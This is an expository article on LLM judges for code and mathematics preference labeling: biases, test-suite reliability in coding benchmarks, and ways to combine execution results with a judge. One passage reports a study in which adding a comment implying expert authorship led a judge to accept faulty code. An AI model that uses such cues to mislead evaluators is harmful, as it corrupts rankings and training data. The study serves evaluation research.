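# Giving Language-Model Judges Execution Results and Verified Answers When They Label Preferences

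## How a language-model judge labels preferences

A language-model judge, or LLM judge, is a language model that developers use to compare or score answers written by other models. Developers rank models by its choices and train new models on them, so its mistakes affect both the rankings and the new models. On code and mathematics, judges typically err by choosing an incorrect answer that looks better than the correct one. One remedy is to give the judge external evidence, such as a program's output or a verified solution, but whether this works depends on more than the quality of the evidence.

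*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the basic setting as $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$. Here $x$ is the material under evaluation, $C$ is everything else the developer gives the judge (instructions, a scoring guide, perhaps a reference solution), and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. The judge can base its verdict only on $x$, $C$ and what it learned in training.

People labeled preferences before models did, and they still label some. The main reason to use a model is that it is cheaper. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimates that a preference label costs about a dollar or more from a person and under a cent from a strong model.

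### One prompt, two answers

Take an invented case. A user asks for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, or None if the list has no such number. One model writes answer A, and adds a paragraph on why a single pass beats sorting:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    """Return the second-largest distinct value in nums, or None."""
    largest = second = 0      # the best two values so far
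    for n in nums:            # one pass, no sorting needed
        if n > largest:
            second, largest = largest, n
        elif largest > n > second:
            second = n
    return second or None
```

Another model writes answer B, with no comments and no explanation:

```python
def second_largest(nums):
    s = sorted(set(nums))
    return s[-2] if len(s) > 1 else None
```

B is correct. A works on every list of positive numbers but not on negative ones, because it starts both of its running values at zero and no negative number is greater than zero. For the list −5, −2, −9, it returns None instead of −5. This list is a counterexample, which is a legal input on which a program gives a wrong result or fails.

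Next, the developer builds the judge's prompt. The standard template comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), and Lambert still prints it as the example in late 2026. The developer pastes in the user's question and the two answers, under the names Assistant A and Assistant B. The judge's instructions are to act impartially and to weigh accuracy alongside five other criteria: helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge must write a short comparison, then give its verdict as A, B, or C for a tie.

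For this pair, the judge might write that both functions find the second-largest value, that A avoids the overhead of sorting and has clear documentation, and that B is terse, and then choose A. Only the first of these remarks is false.

The developer then runs the prompt again with the answers in the opposite order, because judges sometimes choose an answer by its position. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same answer wins both times, and otherwise record a tie. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) reports one accuracy figure that excludes inconsistent pairs. Neither rule catches the error when the judge wrongly prefers A for its comments, because it will prefer A in either position.

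Mittal and colleagues write each stored preference label as $(x, y_A, y_B, w)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the two answers, and $w$ is the choice, either −1 or 1. The label has no field for why one answer won. In some collection schemes, labellers rate how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-step scale, but according to Lambert, developers usually reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser before training.

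The judging described so far is pairwise. In pointwise judging, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10, and the developer then compares the scores. Pointwise judging scales better, because comparing 100 models two at a time means 4,950 pairings. But Zheng and colleagues warn that separate scores can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift when the developer changes the judge model.

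Three biases come up constantly in work on judges.

- Position bias is a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, often the first, whatever it contains.
- Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour the longer answer even when it is less clear or less accurate.
- Self-preference bias is a tendency to favour answers that the judge model wrote itself.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, illustrate length bias with two answers that both falsely claim 3.11 is greater than 3.8. One adds the words "As we all know, in mathematics" before the claim, and a judge with length bias picks that one. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had too little data to determine whether judges favor their own answers, though Lambert cites later work that found they do. Mittal and colleagues found strong position bias in code completion, code editing and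 coding chat. In chat, the judges also preferred longer explanations, while developers preferred shorter ones.

### What the labels are for

The classic use is to train a reward model. This is a language model that outputs a single number instead of text: give it a prompt and an answer, and it returns a score. Developers fit the scores to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each answer as having a hidden strength and each label as a noisy reading of which strength is greater. With scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that A beats B is

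$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. Add ten to both and nothing changes.

Suppose a half-trained reward model already prefers the correct function, scoring B at 1.5 and the faulty A at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives B a 73% chance of winning and A 27%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded winner. If the judge had chosen B, the loss would be −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. The judge chose A, so the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training pushes A's score up and B's down. This push is about 2.7 times as strong as the one the correct label would have given, and it would be stronger still if the model had been more confident in B.

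One such label among thousands would have little effect, but a judge that favors comments and long explanations makes errors that are all in the same direction. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while preference data from models has low noise and high bias. Averaging over more labels removes noise but not bias.

The developer then uses the reward model to train the model that people will talk to. That model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The full procedure is still called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though much of the feedback no longer comes from humans.

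Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces each score with

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the probability that the model in training writes answer $y$ with the probability that a frozen reference copy does, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to that copy. Minimising the same loss makes the model favour the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than it did at the start. With the label from the example, the model moves towards writing functions like A. Training uses no separate reward model, so a developer has one fewer place to notice the problem.

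Developers can also use labels to rank models, without any training. The developer collects answers from several models to the same prompts, has the judge compare them in pairs, and counts the wins. Zheng and colleagues report each model's average win rate against all the others. The developer can also fit the Bradley-Terry formula with one score per model, where a lead of 1 again means winning about 73% of the time. A wrong label here gives credit to the wrong model, and if the judge's errors systematically favor presentation, the model with the best presentation moves up the ranking. Presentation here means everything about an answer except whether it is right, including length, layout, comments, tone and readability.

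### Why code and mathematics are hard cases

How an answer reads is most of what there is to judge in a travel blog post, but not in a program. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) gives reasons why findings about judges of prose may not carry over to code. A program runs, and its meaning is strict. A tiny edit can make a correct program wrong, while two correct programs can share hardly a line. Answer A's only fault is that it uses zero to mean "no number yet", once in the starting values and again in the last line. The loop between them is fine, so a judge that goes by overall resemblance to good code will miss the fault.

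Finding that zero requires questioning the starting value, thinking of a list with only negative numbers, and tracing the loop through it step by step. A judge that only reads has to do all this by writing out the steps in text. That is feasible for a ten-line function, but not for a program that loops a million times before it fails. A computer would only need to run that program once. Judging presentation takes none of this effort because the evidence is visible on the page.

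Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) write in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* that an annotator, human or machine, who does not properly understand the code may fall back on higher-level features such as style. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* of style directly misleading a judge. The judge first marks a faulty program as wrong, then accepts it as correct after the researchers add only a comment implying that an expert wrote it.

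The same pattern appears in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, a word problem and two answers to judge. In the problem, a man buys five books at 20 dollars each, three at 30 and two at 45. The first answer was 115 dollars and the second was 295. Both were wrong, since the correct total is 280. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 and declared the second answer correct. When asked the same question without the two answers, it got 280.

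That was in 2023, and the leading models can now do sums of this size, but the mechanism still matters. The judge was able to find the right answer, but a confident wrong answer in the prompt led it to miscalculate. So a model's skill at solving a kind of problem does not guarantee that it will judge other models' solutions equally well. Skill also cannot replace missing evidence. You et al. point out that a judge confined to the supplied text cannot produce outside evidence, such as the result of running the code. Someone must add that evidence to $C$ or give the judge a way to fetch it.

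### The argument for supplying a correctness signal

A correctness signal is evidence, from outside the judge's own reading, about whether an answer is right. Examples include a passed or failed test and a verified final answer. The argument for giving judges these signals seems obvious, and it has four premises.

1. Unaided judges often cannot tell which answer is correct.
2. The signal is accurate.
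3. The judge uses the signal properly.
4. Correctness should decide the label.

Conclusion: supplying the signal gives better preference labels.

The argument needs all four to be true, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. If the first is false, the judge would have chosen B anyway, and the developer gained nothing by running the code.

The second problem is that weak evidence can leave the judge worse off than no evidence. Suppose the developer tests the two functions on ten lists, all of positive numbers, and both pass. The results make A look correct, so the judge chooses between the functions by their comments and explanations.

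Premise 3 is about the judge. It might be shown that A returns None for −5, −2 and −9 and still choose A, because A's documentation is much better and the failure seems rare. It might also give the results too much weight. If B crashed because the test machine lacked a library, the judge could treat the error message as proof of a fault in B's code.

The first three premises show at most that the labels track correctness. Calling those labels better requires a fourth premise, that a label ought to record correctness, and no measurement of the judge can establish it. Findeis and colleagues note that annotators who attend only to functional correctness may miss traits, such as readability, that separate an excellent answer from a merely correct one. Lambert notes that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct, only better than the other one. If only correctness mattered and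 the tests were complete, developers could pair passing answers with failing ones automatically, as Lambert describes for mathematics, and would not need a judge. A judge is useful when both answers pass, both fail, or the tests leave room for doubt, and in those cases the label has to depend on something besides the test results.

The choice also affects how researchers score a judge. Some benchmarks label each pair by which answer is objectively right, and others by which answer people voted for. A user whose lists contain only positive numbers might well vote for A, which would work just as well for them. A judge that chose B for that user would be marked right on a benchmark based on correctness and wrong on one based on human votes.

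## Kinds of correctness signal and how they reach the judge

A program can run without an error and still fail its tests, or pass its tests and still be wrong. Checking the second premise, that the signal is accurate, therefore requires first specifying what the signal is supposed to show. Judges of code and mathematics can get five kinds of signal, and each establishes something different.

### What each signal establishes

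The simplest signal is the raw output of a run, which may be printed text, an error message if the program crashed, or a screenshot if it drew something. Answer A from the invented example outputs None when run on −5, −2, −9. This shows what the program did on one input on one machine, but not what it should have done. None is the right result for some lists, so a judge that sees only the input and the output still has to work out that the second-largest number is −5. Engineers call this the test-oracle problem, where an oracle is whatever supplies the expected result.

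A test verdict depends on expected results that someone has already written down, known as the oracle. A pass means that the program produced those results on the inputs in the suite. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audit 33 studies of how researchers test patches, which are changes to existing code. They call a patch that passes "plausible" and reserve "correct" for one that behaves as intended on every input it might receive.

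A failed test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the fault may lie in the program, the expected result, or the software that runs the tests. Wu and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers repaired only the software that reads the test logs, and this changed the recorded outcomes of 79 patches on a single benchmark. An older benchmark tested patches to the PHP interpreter with a setup that used the patched interpreter to help judge its own tests.

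The third signal is a match with a reference answer. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of LLM judges in software engineering, lists the reference as an optional input to the judge. In mathematics, the reference is usually a final number or expression. If the reference is correct, a match shows that the final answer is correct, but not that the reasoning is sound. Deciding whether two expressions match also produces errors.

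For code, the reference is a whole program, and comparing its text with a candidate's is little use. In one study that Wu and colleagues cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed in their code from the developers' own. So engineers run both programs on the same inputs and look for differences in behavior, a method called differential testing.

A and B return different results for −5, −2, −9, but you can't tell from this alone that A is the faulty one. Even a difference from a trusted reference may be harmless, because the task may not specify the behavior. Wu and colleagues discuss an audit called PatchDiff, which compared 877 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests with the developers' own fixes and found suspicious differences in 260. Reviewers inspected 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

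A counterexample is much stronger evidence than passed tests, because one legal input on which a program fails proves the program wrong, however many tests it has passed. But *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that failing to find a counterexample does not establish that a program is right.

Proving a counterexample requires checking both that the input is legal and that the program's result is wrong. If a problem promises a graph without cycles, for example, failing on a graph with a cycle doesn't show that the program is incorrect. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had AI agents write hard tests for 106 problems from the contest site AtCoder, then ran the tests on programs that the site had accepted. They used the answer that eight accepted programs agreed on as the expected result, and checked legality with a separate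 checker that a model had written from the problem statement alone.

One agent's tests produced 729 repeatable failures. In 125 of these, a wider vote among accepted programs showed that the reference was wrong, and 123 of the 125 came from a single problem. Another 15 were only rounding differences. That left 589 wrong programs that AtCoder had accepted. The legality checker ruled out 1,094 programs from the other agents' findings because they had failed only on illegal inputs.

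Formal verification proves that no violating input exists, while an audit only searches for one (*SWE-Proof*, 2026). But a proof needs a formal statement of what the program should do, which users who ask for a Python function typically don't supply.

The fifth signal is a computation that the judge sets up itself. The judge might solve the mathematics problem in Python and compare its result with the final answers, or write and run its own tests. The computer's arithmetic is reliable, but the judge decides what to compute. If it misreads the question, its tests will be wrong in the same way, and an answer that shares the mistake will pass.

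Wu and colleagues report how often this kind of test misleads coding agents. Among patches that passed model-written tests, 50 of 229 (22%) by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 (33%) by GPT-4o failed the tests the researchers had held back. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so the rates may well be lower today. SWEPatchTest, another benchmark they discuss, sets a harder task. The best setup wrote tests that distinguished the buggy program from the developers' fix in 59% of tasks, but its tests also classified every sampled patch correctly in only 9%.

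### How often test suites are wrong

Several audits from 2026 measure how reliable test verdicts are. Many examine SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks in which a model gets a real problem report from an open-source project and writes a patch. The tests come from the project developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that people screened for fairness, and the public part of SWE-bench Pro has 731 harder ones.

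Weak tests pass wrong code. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on patches from the 30 top-ranked systems. Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. In one task, the patch must give a database password to another program that accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that never convert the password to text and fail when it is a number.

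Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, used a stricter rule. An agent read each passing attempt, looked for a requirement it might violate, and wrote a test for that requirement. The test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the prompt required the tested behavior. Even so, these tests refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) across five benchmarks.

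On SWE-bench Verified alone, Yao and colleagues refuted 7.6% of passing attempts, Yu and colleagues refuted 19.8%, and *SWE-Proof* refuted 26.8%. The audits used different patches, which must explain part of the spread, but they also counted errors differently. *SWE-Proof* counts any test that the agent's patch fails and the reference passes, which isn't enough to distinguish an error from a harmless difference. The 7.6% figure is the safest estimate of how often passing patches break something the task asked for.

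Yao and colleagues found that the share of passing attempts that are actually wrong ranges from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon. This sevenfold difference is mostly due to dividing by passing attempts, rather than to differences in how often the test suites pass wrong attempts. On an easy benchmark, most attempts are right, so most passing attempts are right too.

The share of *wrong* attempts that pass matters more for labeling, and we can estimate it from the published counts. On SWE-bench Verified, 195 of 1,000 attempts failed the official tests, and the audit refuted another 61 that had passed. If all 256 were wrong, 24% of the wrong attempts passed the tests. The same calculation gives about 24% for SWE-bench Pro, 25% for SkillsBench, 27% for DeepSWE and 23% for SWE-Marathon. By this measure, each of the five suites passes roughly a quarter of wrong attempts, including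 DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon, whose designers wrote new tests specifically to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones.

Contest problems seem to have better tests, probably because the people who set the problems are trying to catch wrong programs, while a developer's tests usually confirm one particular fix. Xie and colleagues checked 20,375 accepted programs and found 589 faulty ones (2.9%) with one agent and 906 with all five, so at least 4.4% were faulty. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a smaller check, in which the full judge of the contest site LeetCode rejected four of 216 passing patches.

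Test results are less reliable for short functions with only a few visible tests. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), 110 of 1,020 programs that passed the visible tests failed a larger hidden suite. The paper warns that "correct" in its results means only that a program passed the hidden suite. The same caveat applies to most correctness benchmarks for code, including those used to score judges.

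Tests can also fail correct code. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a date-picking form must stop crashing when someone enters a very large year. The test requires the form to return exactly the string "0-0-0", which is not in the bug report, so a patch that stops the crash but returns the values the user typed fails. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call such tests overspecified. They had two models judge whether every reasonable fix would pass, and flagged a task when both judged that some would fail. This method flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks. On tasks already known to be overspecified or sound, it caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

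They then had a model loosen the flagged tests on SWE-bench Verified and reran 2,186 patches that had failed, of which 61% now passed. Not all of those patches are correct, since looser tests also let more wrong code through. When they forced the same loosening on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

OpenAI has audited two coding benchmarks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks and finds serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so a patch that gives the function another name fails before any test runs. OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model often failed them, so 59.4% is not a rate for the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least 16% of the full 500 are flawed. OpenAI then recommended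 SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after the second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the Pro tasks are broken. Some of these tasks have tests that are too strict or too weak, and some have prompts that omit or misstate what the tests require.

None of these figures directly gives the share of correct patches that fail, but Aggarwal and Hu's figures allow a rough estimate for SWE-bench Verified. They imply that a top-30 system passes about 373 of the 500 tasks on average and would pass about 44 more with the loosened tests. If the patches in both groups are all correct, the original tests fail about one correct patch in ten.

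Adding tests helps with the first kind of error but can make the second worse. Yu and colleagues checked their new tests by hand and had to revise or remove those for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests required some quirk of the reference patch. In *CodeAssay* (2026), repairing a benchmark's tests, task descriptions and reference solutions changed 170 of 1,890 labels, 83 from pass to fail and 87 from fail to pass.

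### From test errors to label errors

These error rates translate into label errors in a simple way. Take a pair in which one answer is correct and the other wrong. Suppose that correct code passes the tests with probability 0.95, that wrong code passes with probability 0.20, and that the two results are independent. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Wrong answer passes | Wrong answer fails |
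|---|---|---|
| Correct answer passes | 19%: undecided | 76%: tests pick the right answer |
| Correct answer fails | 1%: tests pick the wrong answer | 4%: undecided |

The tests pick the right answer in 76% of pairs and the wrong one in 1%. In the remaining 23%, both answers pass or both fail, so the tests cannot separate them. If the developer labels those pairs at random, half of those labels are correct, which brings the total to 87.5% of all pairs.

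Write $s$ for the probability that correct code passes and $w$ for the probability that wrong code does. The accuracy of tests plus a coin is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{s - w}{2}$$

Accuracy depends only on the difference between $s$ and $w$, so failing an extra 5% of correct programs lowers it as much as passing an extra 5% of wrong ones. The formula holds even if the two answers' results aren't independent. If they tend to pass or fail together, the tests decide fewer pairs, but the share of pairs decided correctly minus the share decided wrongly stays the same. With the rough estimates for SWE-bench Verified, $s = 0.90$ and $w = 0.24$, the accuracy is 83%.

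An LLM judge can replace the coin. In the first example, a judge that is right on 70% of the undecided pairs would raise the total to 92%. But these pairs are harder than average. In 19 of every 23, both answers passed, so the wrong one has an error that the tests missed and the judge may miss too. If the judge then relies on comments and length, it could do worse than the coin. If it were right on only 40% of the undecided pairs, the total would be 85%. Its mistakes would also tend to favor one style instead of being random like the coin's.

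### Four ways to combine the signal with the judge

In the simplest design, the developer first runs both answers, writes each one's results below it in the prompt, and asks the judge to choose as usual. In the notation $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, the results become part of $C$, and nothing else changes. This takes only one call to the judge, but the developer has to choose the evidence before knowing where the judge's verdict will be uncertain, and nothing in the design fixes how much weight the judge gives it.

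In the second design, the judge gathers the evidence itself by calling tools. You et al. write this as a loop. At step $t$, the judge has a state $s_t$, which initially holds only the question and the answers. It picks an action using its policy, $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$, such as running one answer on a certain list. The tool returns an observation, $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$, which the judge adds to its state to get $s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$. The loop ends at step $T$, when the judge turns its last state into the verdict, $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$.

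Deng and colleagues give their judge, ARBITER, a problem and a single program. ARBITER can run Python code and shell commands in an isolated environment, but it cannot see the official tests or a reference solution. It then submits a verdict, a diagnosis and, if it suspects the program fails when run, a short script that prints a counterexample. A separate system checks whether the counterexample is a legal input and breaks the program. ARBITER and another judge, TIR-Judge, were both trained to use tools, while Findeis and colleagues at Apple prompt existing models to use them.

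The third design keeps two scores and adds them. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, define the total for answer $y$ to prompt $x$ as

$$r(x, y) = \lambda \, r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i \, a_i(x, y)$$

The first term is the score from an ordinary reward model, which represents what people tend to prefer. Each $a_i$ is the result of one correctness check, and $A_x$ is the set of checks that suit the prompt. The weights $\lambda$ and $w_i$ determine how much each part counts. Peng and colleagues set all of them to 1.

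In their system, a language model reads the prompt and decides whether to run each of two checks. The first check finds the factual claims on which the two answers disagree, gathers evidence about them, and gives each answer a 0 or a 1. The second lists the prompt's hard constraints, such as a word limit, writes a Python script to test each one, and averages the results. The system then adds the results of these checks to the score from a reward model called ArmoRM.

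ArmoRM alone averaged 56.5% across three benchmarks of answer pairs. Adding the checks, run by the small model GPT-4o mini, raised the average to 72.5%, although GPT-4o mini on its own scored only 45.9%. To test whether adding a second model's score would have worked as well, Peng and colleagues replaced both checks with a plain score from GPT-4o mini. On RM-Bench, where the two answers often differ by a factual error, accuracy fell from 73.1% to 55.4%, so most of the gain there came from the checks.

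The result is stronger evidence for the design than for its use on code, because neither check tests whether a program or a calculation is right. By default, the factual evidence came from the model's own memory. When the researchers supplied Google results instead, the average slipped to 70.3%, and they suggest the search may have returned irrelevant material. The constraint scripts were therefore the only outside signal in the best version.

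Peng and colleagues also used the scores to label training pairs for DPO. This time, the small open model Llama 3 8B ran most of the checks. When the model being trained had written the answers, training on the new labels gave better results than training on ArmoRM's labels on all seven test benchmarks. When the answers came from a mix of other models, the results were better on four benchmarks and worse on three.

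Adding a correctness score to a preference score requires deciding how much style should make up for an error. With every weight at 1, passing a check is worth one point, so an answer that fails the check still beats one that passes if its preference score is more than a point higher.

The fourth design, a gate, allows no such exchange. The tests run first and remove every answer that fails, and the judge ranks the rest. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses to repair its own software. When a test in Meta's code fails, an AI agent writes a patch. The pipeline reruns the test and continues only if it now passes. A judge built on Meta's Llama model then accepts or rejects the patch, guided by ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones. Accepted patches go through the company's wider automatic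 tests and then to a human engineer.

Meta's judge looks at one patch at a time, so it filters patches and does not rank them. It also assesses something different from what the test checks. A patch can pass the test but still be disliked by engineers, perhaps because it relies on an outdated library or makes needless style changes.

To evaluate the judge, engineers labeled 244 patches, finding 57 acceptable and 187 unacceptable. The judge rejected 83 patches, 72 of them correctly, but accepted 115 of the 187 unacceptable ones. (The paper's results table has the two class labels swapped, so these figures follow the counts in its text.) Among the patches it accepted, 29% were acceptable, compared with 23% of all 244. From February to April 2025, the pipeline sent engineers 1,589 patches, and they merged 405. Maddila and colleagues do not report what would have happened without the judge.

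Many of the engineers' comments were about problems with the tests that the gate relies on. In a sample of 100 comments, 47 were about tests that someone had already fixed or that were flaky, meaning they pass and fail unpredictably. Meta responded by rerunning each test to confirm that it fails reliably before the agent starts work. Another six comments were about whether to change the program or the test, and in one case the right fix was to correct a typo in the test.

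### One pair through all four

The designs can produce different labels from the same evidence, as the two functions from the earlier example show. A has clear documentation but fails on lists like −5, −2, −9, while B is terse and correct. Suppose a reward model gives A a preference score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.3, and the judge tends to favor documented code. The developer first tests both functions on ten lists of positive numbers, then adds −5, −2, −9 as an eleventh list.

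| Design | Label with ten tests | Label with eleven tests |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in the prompt | A | B, if the judge takes the failure seriously |
| Tools that the judge calls | B, if the judge tries a suitable list | The same, since it writes its own tests |
| Added score | A, by 1.8 to 1.3 | A or B, depending on how the tests count |
| Gate | A | B |

With ten tests, both functions pass them all. In three of the designs, the judge then decides by presentation and chooses A. Only the judge with tools can still find the fault, and only if it tries negative numbers.

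With eleven tests, A fails one, so the gate removes it regardless of its documentation. A judge that reads the results in its prompt will probably choose B, but it could treat one failure in eleven as minor. With the added score, the outcome depends on how correctness is scored, which a developer might settle without much thought. If the correctness score is the share of tests passed, A gets 0.91 and still wins, by 1.71 to 1.30. If it is 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise, B wins by 1.3 to 0.8.

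The gate looks best in this table, but it depends most on the tests. Suppose the eleventh test instead checks whether the function has a docstring (a line of description at the top), which the user never requested. A has one and B does not, so the gate removes B, the only correct answer, before it reaches the judge. A judge given the same result in its prompt could at least identify the test as irrelevant to the request, though this judge might still choose A for its documentation.

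## How accurate judges are without tools

One reason to give judges tools is that they often cannot tell which answer is correct without them. Researchers have measured how often judges choose the wrong answer, but the same score, such as 70%, can mean very different things on different benchmarks.

### Two standards of accuracy

Judge accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge's label matches the benchmark's label. The benchmark's label marks either the correct answer (a correctness benchmark) or the answer people chose (a human-vote benchmark). Suppose 100 pairs each contain one correct and one wrong answer, and users voted for the correct one in 60 of them. A judge that always picks the correct answer would score 100% against the correctness labels and 60% against the human votes.

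Real judges show a similar gap between picking correct answers and matching developers' choices. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct answer in 80% of pairs. Mittal and colleagues tested the same model on choices that developers had made between two pieces of code. It agreed with 68% of their choices in code completion, 65% in coding chat and only 54% in code editing, even though the researchers had left out every pair on which its verdict changed when the two pieces were swapped.

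Some of this disagreement arises because judges and developers have different priorities. In code completion, judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code works, and less to clarity. Developers also disagree with each other. On 30 examples of each task, human annotators' majority choice matched the original developer's choice only 67% to 83% of the time. A judge's low agreement with developers' votes therefore doesn't show that it can't recognize correct code. Correctness benchmarks test the first premise better, because that premise is about correctness.

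### Chance, answer order and saturation

With two options, random guessing is right on 50% of pairs. If the judge may also declare a tie but the benchmark has no ties, random guessing is right on about 33%.

In *3DCodeBench* (2026), people compared pairs of 3D models generated by code and could vote for either one, a tie, or "both bad". Gemini 3 Flash, reading only the code, matched 57% of the votes. Chance for this judge was about 42%, rather than the 25% expected with four options, because it never chose a tie or "both bad" and the published figures imply that about 84% of the votes had a winner. When it saw images of the finished models instead of the code, it matched 64%.

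Studies also differ in how they score a judge whose verdict changes with the order of the answers. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs in both orders. It is right both times on 60, wrong both times on 20, and changes its verdict on the other 20. Averaging over the two orders, as Jiang and colleagues do, gives an accuracy of 70%. Dropping the 20 inconsistent pairs gives 75%, and counting them as errors gives 60%. Mittal and colleagues report accuracy with inconsistent pairs dropped, along with a lower figure that appears to count them as errors. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 54% on code editing by the first measure and 39% by the second.

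A benchmark is saturated when the best judges get nearly every pair right. Its scores are then no longer useful for distinguishing good judges from better ones, and many of the remaining errors may be due to mistakes in the benchmark's labels.

### How the benchmarks build their pairs

Five benchmarks appear repeatedly in this research. The details of RewardBench below come from *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), and those of JudgeBench and PPE Correctness mainly from *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

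| Benchmark | Size | Answers | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,977 pairs | From real conversations and training data | Varies by topic |
| RM-Bench | 1,327 prompts, nine pairs each | One right and one wrong answer, each in three styles | Tests for code, known answers for mathematics |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs | 350 pairs by GPT-4o, 270 by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Objective correctness |
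| PPE Correctness | 2,555 prompts, 32 answers each | From language models | Tasks with checkable answers |
| CodeJudgeBench | 5,352 pairs | From recent models, on contest problems | Tests or known outputs |

The construction matters because style can reveal the label. If most of the correct answers come from a model that writes careful comments, a judge that favors comments will score well without checking any code. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) shows this kind of leak in a version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, that has one correct and one incorrect answer to each question. A simple classifier using only six surface features, chiefly negation, scored clearly above chance.

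JudgeBench takes both answers from the same model as one safeguard, according to *FastGuide* (2026). *RTLC* (2026) notes that JudgeBench's labels come from external checks, never from crowdsourced votes.

RM-Bench directly measures how much style affects a judge's choice between right and wrong answers. As Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) explain in *Patterning in Practice*, each answer has a short version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every right version with every wrong one gives nine pairs. The correct answer has the richer style in the three Easy pairs, the styles match in the three Normal pairs, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the three Hard pairs. A judge that always chose the richer style, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard.

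Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on a public preference dataset. It scored 88% on Easy pairs, 71% on Normal pairs and 42% on Hard pairs, the last of which is worse than chance. They then retrained it with different weights on the training pairs to reduce its reliance on style. Accuracy rose by 14 points on Hard pairs, but fell by 14 on Easy pairs and 1.5 on Normal pairs. The retrained model relied less on style, but it was no better at telling correct responses from incorrect ones when style gave no clue.

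Other reward models have improved much more. *RM-Bench* (2024) concluded that even the leading ones could hardly beat chance when style favored the worse answer. A Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which is trained for scoring and is not a general model with a judging prompt, now scores 96.0% overall and 93.5% on Hard in a table that Wang and colleagues reproduce. JudgeBench's coding pairs had also become too easy by 2025, when Jiang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro got nearly all of them right. They attributed this to the answers coming from older models such as GPT-4o, whose mistakes are easier to spot.

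### CodeJudgeBench

Jiang and colleagues therefore collected answers from stronger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, to 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. They used them to test 26 judges on three tasks:

- In code generation, the judge picks the program that solves a problem. The correct one passed every test and the other failed at least one.
- In code repair, the judge also sees a faulty program and its error message, and picks the repair that works.
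- In test generation, the judge sees two tests, each an input with a claimed output, and picks the one whose output is right.

General-purpose judges first had to write their own solution, then choose without the option of a tie. A selection of the scores shows the spread:

| Judge | Reasons at length | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
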